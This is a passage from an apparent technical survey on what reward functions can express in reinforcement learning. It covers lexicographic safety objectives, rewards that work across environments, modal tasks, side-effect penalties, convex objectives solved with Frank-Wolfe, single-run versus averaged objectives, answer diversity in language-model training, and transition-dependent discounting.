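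They also give a simple condition under which two numbers suffice. Suppose one outcome is so bad that any chance of it, however small, is worse than every safe alternative. The first number, u₁, is then minus the probability of that catastrophe, and the second, u₂, measures ordinary reward. If an event e that is neither catastrophic nor final comes before a future τ, then

u₁(e, τ) = u₁(τ)

u₂(e, τ) = (1 + u₁(τ)) r(e) + γ(e) u₂(τ).

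The factor 1 + u₁(τ) is the probability that the future is safe. With a 10 percent chance of catastrophe ahead, a reward of 5 counts as 4.5, because rewards collected before a catastrophe count as zero.

Shakerinava and colleagues prove that such processes, unlike constrained ones, always have a stationary deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state, provided every entry of the vector is discounted. They attribute the difference to independence, which lexicographic preferences satisfy and constraints violate. The safety entry above is not discounted, so the theorem does not directly cover the safety-first case. If the number of steps is fixed, one can still find the best policy by working backward from the end.

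The greater drawback is that the second objective matters only when two options are exactly equally safe. If the ramp carries a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal accident and the lift a slightly higher one, the cart must take the ramp, however slow the ramp is. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that lexicographic objectives suit only aims that nobody would trade off, which may be uncommon in practice. A constraint with a small permitted risk avoids this rigidity but introduces the randomization described above.

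### Is one number enough?

In their 2021 paper *Reward is enough*, David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argue that a single reward number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and that a solution to the general problem of maximizing reward also solves its special cases. The axioms support using a single number, because an agent must eventually choose between its aims, and if its choices among lotteries satisfy independence and continuity, one utility function describes them all. Bowling and colleagues observe that the extra expressive power of vector rewards requires violating at least one axiom.

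In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply that a single reward is the special case, since it is a vector with one entry. They also point out that maximizing a weighted sum of the objectives can never select certain compromises. Suppose three deterministic policies have values of (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) on two objectives. If the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, the middle policy always scores 4, while the better of the other two scores at least 5.

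That objection is weaker if the agent may randomize, because an even mixture of the two extreme policies achieves (5, 5), which beats the compromise's (4, 4) on both objectives. But Szepesvári notes that randomization raises problems of accountability and explanation, for instance in autonomous driving. A designer who rules it out may well want the compromise.

Vamplew and colleagues also argue, without relying on randomization, that an agent that has learned about each objective separately can adapt almost at once when priorities change. If the hospital later decides that quiet matters more than speed, an agent that has learned only from the weighted total has no record of how much noise each of its behaviors makes.

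## Tasks that must hold across environments or concern what is possible

The results so far assume a fixed environment, but designers often want a reward that works in several. For example, a hospital chain that buys the same cart for ten buildings would like to use one reward in all of them, and an engineer who trains a robot in a simulator needs a reward that still works in the real world.

### One reward for several environments

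If the environments share their states and actions, the linear program that builds a reward needs only a small change. A policy's occupancy measure differs from one environment to the next, but the reward vector R does not. When the task ranks π₁ above π₂, the designer writes one constraint for each environment E,

R · (ρ_E(π₁) − ρ_E(π₂)) ≥ ε,

and solves for a single R and a single ε. Proposition 4.6 of Abel and colleagues states that this method finds a common reward in polynomial time whenever one exists, for all three forms of task. With sets of acceptable policies, it is still enough to compare against the fringe, because the transitions play no part in deciding which policies belong to it. However, the running time is polynomial in the number of environments on the list, and that number can be huge. A building with 20 doors, each either open or locked, already counts as more than a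 million environments.

By Theorem 4.7, a task can have a reward in every environment on the list but no reward that works in all of them, so checking each environment separately is not enough. In Abel and colleagues' example, the start state leads to s₁ or s₂ with equal probability. In the first environment, action 1 keeps the agent where it is and action 2 moves it to the other state. In the second, the two actions swap effects. The acceptable policies take action 1 in s₁ and action 2 in s₂, so the agent settles in s₁ in the first environment and in s₂ in the second. A reward that depends only on the state would have to favor s₁ in the first environment and s₂ in the second, so no such reward works in both.

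Abel and colleagues acknowledge that this example works only because it excludes rewards that depend on actions. A reward of 1 for action 1 in s₁ and for action 2 in s₂, and 0 otherwise, expresses the task in both environments. They suspected that similar conflicts exist for richer rewards, and one can be built from the hospital example.

Suppose the cart turns left or right in the hall and ends up in room A or room B, where it stays. In each room it either hands out clean linen at every step or picks up used linen at every step. The hospital wants clean linen in the left corridor and used linen in the right one, so it makes two demands:

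- A cart that hands out clean linen in both rooms should turn left rather than right.
- A cart that picks up used linen in both rooms should turn right rather than left.

In the first building, the left corridor leads to A and the right one to B. The second building is its mirror image. A reward function could give 1 for handing out clean linen in A, 1 for picking up used linen in B and 0 for everything else. At γ = 0.9, a cart that earns 1 on every step after the first gets a discounted return of 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9.

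| Policy | Value, first building | Value, mirrored building |
|---|---|---|
| Clean linen, turn left | 9 | 0 |
| Clean linen, turn right | 0 | 9 |
| Used linen, turn left | 0 | 9 |
| Used linen, turn right | 9 | 0 |

The reward meets both demands in the first building and neither in the second. Swapping A and B in the reward makes it meet both demands in the second building, but it then no longer meets both in the first.

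No reward can satisfy the hospital in both buildings, as adding up each policy's values over the two buildings shows. A clean-linen cart that always turns left visits A in one building and B in the other, and so does one that always turns right. Both carts therefore earn the same total in the rooms, so their overall totals can differ only in the rewards for the turns themselves. The first demand requires the total for turning left to be larger. The same sum for used linen requires the total for turning right to be larger, which is a contradiction. The argument holds for any common discount factor, even if the reward for a turn depends on which room it leads to.

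For many tasks, Alice does not need to know precisely which environment Bob will inhabit, although Abel and colleagues take the theorem to show that she does. If a task is a list of permitted actions for each state, penalizing all other actions works in every environment where all policies reach every state. A reward on state-action pairs that expresses a trajectory ordering in one environment also expresses it in every other environment with the same discount factor, because the return of a given sequence of states and actions does not depend on the transition probabilities.

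Designers may also have little reason to want the same ranking of policies in every environment. A policy is a list of actions, and the same list can take the cart to different rooms in different buildings. If the hospital only wants the cart in room A, it wants a left turn in one building and a right turn in another, and a reward for being in room A produces both.

### Tasks about what the agent could do

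The same reward for reaching a place works in different buildings because the agent's experience shows whether it got there. But some tasks concern things that never show up in experience, such as Skalse and Abate's instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state". This requires the agent to keep a return possible even if it never goes back, and whether it can return can depend on transitions that it never tries.

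They call such tasks *modal*, after the philosophical distinction between what is true and what could or must be true. For example, "nothing travels faster than light" describes what happens, while "nothing can travel faster than light" is a stronger claim about what is possible.

A *modal reward* R◇(s, a, P) takes the transition function P as an input along with the state and the action. For example, it might give 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for entering a state from which the agent cannot get back to the start. For any particular P, the modal reward assigns a value to every policy and so ranks them all. Skalse and Abate's Theorem 3 compares these rankings with those of ordinary Markov rewards:

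- **In a single environment, an ordinary reward always exists.** The designer inserts the environment's transition function and sets R(s, a) = R◇(s, a, P). The two rewards are then identical, so they rank all policies the same way.
- **No ordinary reward works in every environment, unless the modal reward is *vacuous*.** "Vacuous" means that some single ordinary reward gives the same ranking as R◇ under every P. A reward that worked everywhere would therefore make R◇ vacuous by definition.

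A vacuous modal reward can still vary with P. For instance, all its values might be twice as large in some environments as in others, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

Because the negative result follows directly from the definition, its importance depends on whether natural modal tasks are vacuous. Skalse and Abate do not prove that the return instruction is non-vacuous, but a small example shows that it is. Suppose the cart leaves the store and parks in the left or right bay, where it can either wait or try the door back to the store. In one building, the left door opens and the right one is locked. In another, the reverse is true. Each step in a bay with no way back incurs a penalty of 1. At γ = 0.9, "park left and wait" is worth 0 in the first building and −9 in the second, while "park right and wait" is worth −9 in the first and 0 in the second.

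Neither policy tries a door, so each produces the same states and actions in both buildings. An ordinary reward must give each policy the same value in both, so it cannot rank the two policies differently from one building to the other. Letting the reward depend on the whole history would not help, because the histories are identical too. Modal tasks differ in this way from the separate-routes rule, which needed only a little memory. Here the state would have to record which doors are locked.

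### Who has to know the environment

Whether an ordinary reward for each environment is enough depends on what the designer is supposed to know. In Abel and colleagues' thought experiment, Alice may know every detail of the environment, even though Bob has to learn from interaction. She can then handle the return instruction by using a simple graph search to find the states with a route back to the start and penalizing all the others.

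Skalse and Abate object to this, as they did to rewards tailored to tree-shaped environments, because it requires detailed knowledge of the environment. The designer would have to list every state from which the agent can return, and a change to the environment, such as a new lock, would make the list wrong. Their objection to writing such a list by hand is a good one, but they also say that a method which requires a model of the environment is arguably not a reinforcement learning method. That goes too far, because many reinforcement learning algorithms learn a model from experience.

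The objection loses much of its force if the agent computes the reward itself. The designer then writes down only the rule R◇, and the agent works out what is possible as it explores. Skalse and Abate outline such a method without implementing it. Alongside the main task, the agent learns how well it could do on one or more side tasks. It can do so with Q-learning, which learns about the best policy for a side task even while the agent follows a different one. For the return instruction, the side task gives 1 for entering the start state. If V₁(s′) is the best achievable value on this side task from the next state, the agent receives

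R(s, a, s′) · tanh V₁(s′),

where tanh is a function that equals 0 at 0 and levels off at 1. A move to a state with no way back thus earns nothing. This formula needs a base reward that is never negative. If the cart loses 1 per step, getting stuck cancels the loss, and the agent has a reason to seek out dead ends.

The same approach can keep an agent away from states that are close to unsafe ones. The side task gives a reward of 1 for entering an unsafe state, with a discount factor of 0.7, and the agent subtracts V₁(s′) from its own reward. The penalty is 1 when an unsafe state is one step away and 0.7⁹, or about 0.04, when it is ten steps away. Skalse and Abate suggest that this margin could help when an agent moves from a simulator to the real world, where the risks may be greater than in the simulator.

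The meaning of "able to return" is less clear when the agent is still learning. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) describe an agent that knows one of two routes leads back but has no idea which. A way back exists, but if a wrong choice is final, any plan fails half of the time. They therefore require a single return policy that succeeds with at least a chosen probability, averaged over the environments the agent considers possible. Deciding whether any policy meets this requirement is NP-hard in general, so their algorithm imposes a stricter condition that it can check efficiently. The stricter condition guarantees safety but may rule out some useful exploration.

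### Rewarding the ability to do other things later

Research on side effects has produced working versions of modal rewards. A side effect is unnecessary damage that the task reward does not mention, such as a vase broken on the way to a goal. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from the idea that damage matters because someone may later want the agent to do something else in the same environment. They add a reward for the ability to complete possible future tasks:

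r(s) = β D(s) Σᵢ F(i) Vᵢ(s).

Each future task i is to reach a particular goal state, and F(i) is the probability of that task, with every state equally likely to be the goal. Vᵢ(s) is the expected value of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps the best policy needs to reach the goal from s. The factor D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before then, and β controls how much the future counts. If the only future task is to reach the start state, the formula rewards the ability to return there.

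Rewarding only that ability works poorly when the task itself requires something irreversible. In a small grid called Box, the agent must push a box out of its way. Pushing it right leaves it movable, while pushing it down traps it in a corner. Neither push can be fully undone, so the agent loses the whole return reward either way and takes the shorter path, which traps the box. If the reward instead covers many possible goal states, trapping the box loses more reward than pushing it right, because it puts more of those states out of reach.

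Rewarding all future tasks creates a different problem, because the agent also gains by stopping other people from using things up. In a grid environment called Sushi, it takes a dish off a conveyor belt before a customer can eat it. Krakovna and colleagues prevent this by comparing the agent's state with a baseline, the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing since the start. In a deterministic environment, a goal that is n steps from the agent's state and n′ steps from the baseline state counts for the smaller of γⁿ and γⁿ′. The agent therefore earns nothing for keeping an option that would have disappeared without it. The reward is no longer Markov in the agent's state alone, because it also depends on the baseline state.

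The table shows the average number of unwanted events per episode for agents trained with Q-learning. In the coin grid, the agent must collect two coins without pushing boxes into positions where it cannot recover the boxes.

| Added reward | Sushi (interference) | Vase | Box | Two coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
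| Future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks, with baseline, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 |

The agents learned the added reward while exploring, using a sample of ten future tasks, so nobody had to list the reversible states in advance. This supports the view that a designer can specify a modal task without knowing the environment. But the grids are tiny, and the exact method ran out of memory on a version with three coins. The neural network approximation averaged 1.04 side effects on that version, compared with 3 for an agent with no added reward.

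The designer must still choose the baseline, and the obvious choices have flaws. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) tested a closely related penalty with the same do-nothing baseline. The agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt, then put it back and let it break, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. Comparing each action with doing nothing for that step removes this incentive, but it can leave delayed damage unpenalized. In an example from the 2020 paper, an agent opens a door to go to the store, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. Once the door is open, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent has no reason to close the door.

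Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied the step-by-step comparison to SafeLife, a game with billions of states. They penalized changes in the agent's ability to earn a single auxiliary reward unrelated to the task. On one type of level, the agent earned 111 percent of the reward and caused 39 percent of the side effects of an agent trained without the penalty. On another, the penalty removed only about a quarter of the side effects. The penalty's weight also had to be chosen carefully, because agents stopped moving altogether when it was very high. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on this method by adjusting the weight as the agent operates, with formal guarantees on how often violations occur.

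## Objectives that are nonlinear in the occupancy measure

A Markov reward function assigns a fixed reward to each visit to a state-action pair, however often the agent has already been there. For some goals, the value of a visit depends on how often the agent makes it. If a hospital wants a robot to patrol its corridors evenly, a visit to the east corridor is worth a lot when the robot rarely goes there and little when it goes there all the time.

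*Convex reinforcement learning* allows such goals by maximizing any concave function f of the occupancy measure, or equivalently minimizing the convex function −f. If f need not be concave, researchers speak of *general utilities*. Here, d denotes the occupancy measure multiplied by 1 − γ, which makes its entries add up to 1.

### Why the best policy may have to randomize

A vector d is the occupancy measure of some policy exactly when its entries are non-negative and the visits to each state balance the arrivals there:

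Σₐ d(s, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σₛ′,ₐ′ P(s | s′, a′) d(s′, a′),

where μ(s) is 1 for the start state and 0 for the others. These linear conditions describe the polytope whose corners are the deterministic policies. A linear function on a polytope always reaches its maximum at a corner, so every Markov reward has an optimal deterministic policy. A concave function can have its only maximum inside.

The smallest example has one state and two actions, lift and ramp. An agent that takes the lift with probability p has d = (p, 1 − p). Suppose the objective is the entropy of d, a measure of how evenly it is spread:

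H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

The entropy is 0 if the agent always takes the same route and 0.61 at p = 0.7, and it reaches its only maximum, 0.69, at p = 0.5. As in the example with a limit on average cost, the value under any Markov reward is linear in p. A Markov reward therefore makes p = 0.5 optimal only if it gives both actions the same reward, which makes every policy optimal.

The same happens in larger environments, because a linear function that peaks inside the polytope, or inside one of its faces, is constant over that whole polytope or face. Zahavy and colleagues state in a lemma that, for some convex objectives, no stationary reward has the same set of optimal policies.

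Concave objectives can also express some of the earlier tasks that Markov rewards cannot. Under the separate-routes rule, the cart must use the lift on one leg and the ramp on the other. Let x be the share of outward trips that use the lift, and y the share of return trips that do. The function −(x + y − 1)² is concave in d, and it equals 0 for both acceptable policies and −1 for both forbidden ones.

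A concave objective can produce any ordering of the deterministic policies that ranks policies with the same occupancy measure equally. The designer chooses a score for each deterministic policy, then gives every other point of the polytope the highest average score of any mixture of deterministic policies that produces that point. The resulting function is concave, and it keeps the chosen scores because deterministic policies are corners of the polytope, and a corner is never a mixture of other points. The designer has less control over randomized policies. For example, the coin-flipping cart that met Miura's lower bounds has x = y = 0.5, so it also gets a perfect score of 0 under the separate-routes objective.

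### Exploration, imitation and diversity

*Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Hazan, Kakade and colleagues, 2018) proposes that an agent in an environment without rewards should learn a policy that visits the states as evenly as possible, by maximizing the entropy of the state distribution. This policy can serve as a starting point for later tasks.

Imitation has the same form. A demonstrator's recorded behavior yields an occupancy measure d_E, and the agent minimizes the distance between its own occupancy measure d and d_E. If the demonstrator sometimes takes one route and sometimes the other, no deterministic policy matches d_E.

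Diversity of behavior is a more difficult objective. DIAYN ("Diversity is all you need") trains several policies, called skills, and rewards each skill z for visiting states from which an observer can tell which skill is active. The reward is log p(z | s) − log p(z), where p(z | s) is the probability the observer assigns to skill z after seeing the agent in state s. Zahavy and colleagues show that this maximizes the average divergence between the distribution of states each skill visits and the distribution for all skills combined. The imitation method GAIL minimizes the same quantity, with the agent and the demonstrator as the two skills. Because the divergence is convex, minimizing it is a convex problem, but maximizing it is not.

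With one state, two actions and two equally likely skills, the divergence is at its maximum of 0.69 when one skill always takes the lift and the other always takes the ramp. Swapping the skills' actions gives a second solution with the same divergence. But averaging the two solutions gives two skills that each take the lift or the ramp with equal probability, and their divergence is 0, the minimum. The methods below depend on averaging, so their guarantees do not cover this case.

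### The Frank-Wolfe method

Hazan and colleagues optimize a concave objective with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm by giving it a new reward in every round. Their method is a version of the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, a classic technique for optimizing over a convex set:

1. Estimate the occupancy measure d of the current mixture of policies.
2. Use the gradient of f at d as a temporary Markov reward.
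3. Find a policy that is optimal, or nearly so, for this reward.
4. Add the policy to the mixture with weight η and multiply the old weights by 1 − η.

To run a mixture, the agent draws one of the policies at the start and follows it throughout. For entropy, the temporary reward of a state is −ln d(s), up to a constant. The reward is 0.69 for a state with half of the visits and 3.00 for a state with 5 percent, so the next policy favors rarely visited states. The gradient is infinite at states with no visits, so Hazan and colleagues add a small number to d(s) inside the logarithm.

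Suppose the hospital's cart should imitate a porter who takes the lift on 70 percent of outward trips and 20 percent of return trips. The objective is to minimize the squared distance between the cart's occupancy measure d and the porter's, d_E. Up to a factor of 2, the temporary reward is d_E − d, which favors whatever the cart does less often than the porter. The table starts from the policy of taking the lift both ways, with γ = 0.9, and weights all policies in the mixture equally, so η is 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4.

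| Policies in the mixture | Lift share, out | Lift share, back | Squared distance | Lift reward minus ramp reward, store | Lift reward minus ramp reward, ward | Next policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.337 | −0.32 | −0.76 | Ramp both ways |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.063 | 0.21 | −0.28 | Lift out, ramp back |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.009 | 0.04 | −0.13 | Lift out, ramp back |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.003 | −0.05 | −0.05 | Ramp both ways |

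The next step overshoots and raises the distance to 0.006, but the swings shrink as each new policy gets less weight. When the shares match the porter's exactly, the temporary reward is 0 everywhere, so it no longer favors any policy. According to Zahavy and colleagues, an imitation algorithm that Abbeel and Ng published in 2004 is essentially this method.

The agent mixes whole policies because averaging their action probabilities can give a worse result. Hazan and colleagues prove that entropy, although concave in d, is not concave in the policy. Suppose an agent chooses left or right twice and ends in a left, middle or right room. One policy goes left first with probability 2/3. After going left, it flips a fair coin for the second choice, and after going right, it goes right again. It reaches each room a third of the time, and so does its mirror image. Averaging the two policies' action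 probabilities gives a policy that reaches the rooms with probabilities 3/8, 1/4 and 3/8, which is less even than either. If the environment is known, one can avoid this problem by searching the polytope directly, as *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does.

Hazan and colleagues prove that about (10β/ε) log(10B/ε) rounds bring the objective within ε of its maximum, where β measures how fast the gradient of f can change and B bounds its size. The number of states does not appear in this bound explicitly, but for entropy it enters through β, because the smoothed logarithm has a rapidly changing gradient. With 100 states and ε = 0.1, their formula for entropy gives about 25 million rounds, each of which involves solving a reinforcement learning problem.

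### A game between a policy and a reward

Zahavy and colleagues place this method in a larger family by rewriting the problem as a game. They minimize a convex cost; with the signs reversed, the argument runs as follows. For any reward vector r, let g(r) be the largest value of f(d) − r · d over all d. The linear function r · d + g(r) then never lies below f(d), and it touches f at d if r is the gradient there. So

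f(d) = min over r of [r · d + g(r)],

and maximizing f means solving

max over d of min over r of [r · d + g(r)].

This step uses Fenchel duality, which describes a concave function by the flat surfaces that touch it from above. A subroutine called the policy player picks d to make the bracket large, and another called the reward player picks r to make it small. For a fixed r, g(r) is a constant, so the policy player's problem is ordinary reinforcement learning with reward r.

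In each round, the reward player chooses a reward based on the policies so far, and the policy player responds with a policy. After K rounds, the algorithm returns the average of the policies. The objective value of this average differs from the best achievable value by at most the sum of the two players' average regrets. A player's regret is how much worse it did than the best fixed choice in hindsight. With standard subroutines, the sum shrinks in proportion to 1/√K.

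If the reward player always picks the best reward against the average of all earlier policies, it picks the gradient at that average. If the policy player also solves each problem completely, the game reduces to Frank-Wolfe, and the porter table shows its first rounds. Other choices give other known algorithms, including GAIL and the moving penalty for constrained problems. In GAIL, the reward player is a classifier trained to distinguish the agent from the demonstrator, and the policy player makes only one update before the reward changes again.

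Zahavy and colleagues show that with a single update per round, the number of samples grows as 1/ε², compared with 1/ε³ when each problem is solved almost completely. This comparison assumes that the reward player knows the occupancy measure, which in practice the agent must estimate, but they conjectured that reusing old data for the estimate would preserve the better rate. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Magd and Vaswani, 2026) proves such a result for large environments whose transitions have a simple description in terms of known features. Its algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ trajectories if it collects fresh ones for every policy and 1/ε² if it reuses them, apart from an error that depends on the class of policies. Both rates match those for ordinary rewards, so the nonlinearity adds little to the amount of data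 needed.

### In what sense reward is enough

Zahavy and colleagues' claim that reward is "enough" for convex problems refers to a sequence of rewards. Each one is Markov, and any standard algorithm can learn from it, but the task is defined by how the rewards change with the agent's behavior, not by any single reward. Even the reward at the solution is useless alone, since it is equal for both actions in the entropy example and zero in the porter example.

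Alice can still communicate with Bob entirely through rewards, but she cannot fix them in advance. She has to watch how Bob behaves and keep adjusting them, or give him a program that computes them from f. Either way she must know f, so f defines the task and the rewards are a means of solving it. As with the moving penalty, methods for maximizing reward still apply, but this does not support the reward hypothesis, which requires one fixed reward function for each goal.

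### Average visits and single runs

All of these objectives apply f to the *expected* visits, but a designer may care instead about the visits in each run. *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes f(E[D]) from E[f(D)], where D is the vector of visits in a single run. The two are equal when f is linear, so the distinction never arises with Markov rewards. When f is concave, E[f(D)] ≤ f(E[D]) by Jensen's inequality, and the gap can be large. The table compares four carts that imitate the porter.

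| Cart | Squared distance of its average visits | Average squared distance of its runs |
|---|---|---|
| Draws one of the four Frank-Wolfe policies at the start | 0.003 | 0.19 |
| Takes the lift with probability 0.7 out and 0.2 back | 0 | 0.020 |
| Always lift out, ramp back | 0.068 | 0.068 |
| Follows a fixed timetable | 0 | 0 |

The Frank-Wolfe mixture matches the porter almost perfectly on average but never resembles the porter in any single run. Even always taking the lift out and the ramp back gives a closer resemblance in a single run. The timetable specifies in advance which trips go by lift. As in the theorem on attitudes to risk, selected discount weights can add up to any share, so some timetable gives lift shares of exactly 0.7 for outward trips and 0.2 for return trips. To follow it, the cart must keep track of time but does not need to randomize.

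If chance plays a part, a policy may need to remember past events as well as know the time. Suppose a robot makes two deliveries from the store and should serve both wards, but chance decides where the first one goes. The robot must then take the second delivery to the other ward. A policy that sees only the robot's location and the time gets this right half of the time, while a policy that remembers the first delivery always gets it right. *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) proves that in some environments, time-dependent policies beat all stationary ones, and history-dependent policies beat all time-dependent ones.

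Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022), in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, illustrate the need for memory with an agent that starts between two rooms and has just enough steps to explore both. If the agent flips a coin whenever it is in the middle, it covers the rooms evenly on average but explores the same room twice in half of its runs. If its moves are deterministic, knowing the time step would be enough to solve this example without memory. More generally, they prove that some *deterministic* history-dependent policy is always optimal for the entropy of a single run. Memory can therefore replace randomness when the objective concerns single runs, although randomness is essential when it concerns average visits.

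This is because a single-run objective becomes an ordinary reward once the state includes the history. The agent gets f(D) at the end of the run and 0 before that, and every ordinary decision process has a deterministic optimal policy. Adding the stock to the state does the same for risk-sensitive objectives, but a history takes far more space than one number. Without discounting, the agent needs only its current state and how many times it has visited each state, because f depends only on the final visit counts. With three states and six steps, there are 729 sequences of states but only 28 possible sets of final counts. With discounting, different histories usually give different totals, so storing the totals instead of the history saves no states.

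The problem is NP-hard in either case. Santos and colleagues prove this for discounted visits using the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a given list add up to a target k. The agent passes the numbers one by one, includes or skips each, and receives a penalty equal to the squared difference between its sum and k. To get a penalty of 0 in a single run, the agent must solve the subset-sum problem. If only the *average* sum has to equal k, the agent can include each number with probability k divided by the total of all the numbers, which requires no search.

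Santos and colleagues therefore use tree search, which simulates possible futures and plans only for the situation the agent is in. On an imitation task in FrozenLake, a small grid game, the average objective value of a run, where lower is better, was 0.07 for random behavior, 0.05 for the policy that is best for average visits, and 0.02 for tree search. Tree search did better in eight of nine tests and tied in the other. But it needs a simulator and a table of visits, and the table becomes impractical in large environments.

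The distinction matters less if the evaluation pools many runs. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues bound the loss from optimizing average visits when the score depends on n pooled runs, and their bound shrinks as 1/√n. But it is so loose that with three states, six steps and 90 percent confidence, it improves on the trivial bound only above about 4,700 runs. Their three small examples of exploration, imitation and risk are stronger evidence. In each, the best policy for average visits does measurably worse in single runs.

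They also suggested that the difference fades when runs are infinitely long. *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2024) disproves this with an agent that chooses one of two rooms and stays there forever. The objective is to minimize the sum of the squared visit shares. If the agent chooses by a fair coin flip at γ = 0.9, this sum is 0.415 for the visit shares averaged over runs, but 0.82 for every single run. For K pooled runs, its expected value is 0.415 + 0.405/K. Longer runs don't close the gap, because the agent never visits the other room.

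### Sets of answers from a language model

The same questions arise when developers train language models with reinforcement learning. The prompt acts as the state and the whole answer as the action. A common measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k independently sampled answers is correct. If each answer is correct with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the fact that pass@k is concave in the policy, because it is concave in p and p is linear in the policy.

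A concave objective does not necessarily require varied answers. For a single prompt, pass@k rises with p, so it ranks policies as the ordinary reward does, and always giving one correct answer is optimal. The two rankings differ only when models trade success on one prompt for success on another. For example, a model that solves each of two prompts half the time has an average pass@2 of 0.75, while a model with the same average success rate that always solves the first and never the second has an average pass@2 of 0.5.

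In *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) obtain an objective that requires variety by scoring sets of answers under an uncertain reward. The method draws a reward function at random, samples n answers from the model and counts only the highest reward among them. Suppose two reward functions are equally likely and each accepts a different answer. With n = 2, a model that always gives the same answer scores 0.5, and one that gives each answer half of the time scores 0.75. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that the even split is the unique optimum for any n of at least 2, and that the same holds for more than two equally likely reward functions. If the first of two reward functions has probability 0.8, the optimal model gives the first answer 80 percent of the time at n = 2 and 59 percent at n = 5, because with more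 samples it can give that answer less often and still be likely to include it.

They tested the method on mathematics problems with four reward functions, each accepting only correct answers within a certain length range. Ordinary training produced answers mostly in the middle of the overall range. The new objective produced answers in all four ranges with no loss of accuracy. The proofs assume that each reward function accepts exactly one answer, so these experiments are the main evidence for realistic cases.

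Here too, memory can replace randomness. A model that had access to its first answer would give the other one next and score 1 instead of 0.75. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) trains a model to write several distinct answers in one output and rewards it for the number of correct ones. The set of answers is then a single action, so an ordinary reward is enough.

Researchers also use nonlinear objectives to fine-tune models that generate images and molecules, for example when a chemist cares more about a few excellent candidates than about the average one. *Flow Density Control* (2025) applies the idea of a changing reward to these models, alternating between linearly approximating the objective and ordinary fine-tuning. *Fenchel Tilting* (2026) first computes the desired distribution of outputs and then fits the model to it, which made fine-tuning 10 to 20 times faster than earlier methods.

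## Discounting and termination as part of the task

Most of the results so far assume that the environment and the discount factor are both fixed. A designer who can choose the discount factor, or let it vary from step to step, can express more tasks, but still can't express the exclusive-or task.

### A discount is a chance of stopping

Suppose the cart's rewards are undiscounted, but after every step the hospital ends the job with probability 1 − γ, whatever the cart has done. The cart is still working at step t with probability γᵗ, so its expected total reward is

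Σₜ γᵗ E[R(sₜ, aₜ)],

which is the start-state value with discount factor γ. At γ = 0.9, the job lasts ten steps on average. The equivalence covers only expected totals. A cart that earns 1 per step has a discounted return of exactly 10, but if the job ends at random it may earn 1 or 40, and a cautious designer would care about the difference.

On this reading, γ determines how long the job is likely to last, and changing it can change which policy is best. Suppose the cart must choose at the start between one large delivery worth 5, after which it stands idle, and a regular round worth 1 at every step. The large delivery is worth 5 at any γ, while the round is worth 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 3.33 at γ = 0.7. The round is the better choice when γ is above 0.8, which means the job lasts more than five steps on average.

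### Discounts that depend on the transition

If γ is the probability of continuing, it need not be the same at every step. White (2016), in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, makes the discount a function γ(s, a, s′) with values from 0 to 1. The return becomes

G = R₀ + γ₁R₁ + γ₁γ₂R₂ + …,

where Rₜ is the reward at step t and γₜ is the discount on the t-th transition. A discount of 0 removes everything that comes later, so it ends the task. White also shows that replacing a random discount with its mean leaves all values unchanged. A transition with a discount of 0.3 is therefore equivalent to one that ends the task with probability 0.7.

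Letting the discount depend on the transition removes the usual division between *episodic* tasks, which end and start again, and *continuing* tasks, which never end. White's example is a chain of three states. The agent moves left or right, gets a reward of -1 per step and finishes by moving right from the third state, which takes it back to the first. The traditional description adds an artificial final state and an outside mechanism that resets the agent. White instead sets the discount to 0 on the finishing transition and to 1 on all others, without changing the environment.

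Discounts that depend only on the state entered would not work here. If entering the first state ended the task, stepping back into it from the second state would end the task too. That step gives a reward of −1, while finishing properly from the second state gives a total of −2, so the agent would move back and forth between the first two states forever. A designer can fix this by inserting an artificial state into every transition, but a task with n states and |A| actions may then grow to |A|n² + n states, which is 495 for the grid with eleven open cells and four moves.

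Discounts between 0 and 1 are useful too. White tested them on a simulated taxi that collects a passenger and drives to a destination, with a small extra cost for every turn. With a discount of 0 at the pickup, the taxi minimized its turns on the way to the passenger but ignored which way it would then be facing, and its total reward was −8. With a discount of 0.1, it gave later turns enough weight to approach from the better side, and the total was −7.7. A constant discount should in theory find the better route as well, but numerical errors prevented it, so the experiment shows only that variable discounts can make a task easier to solve.

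### Enforcing constraints by ending the task

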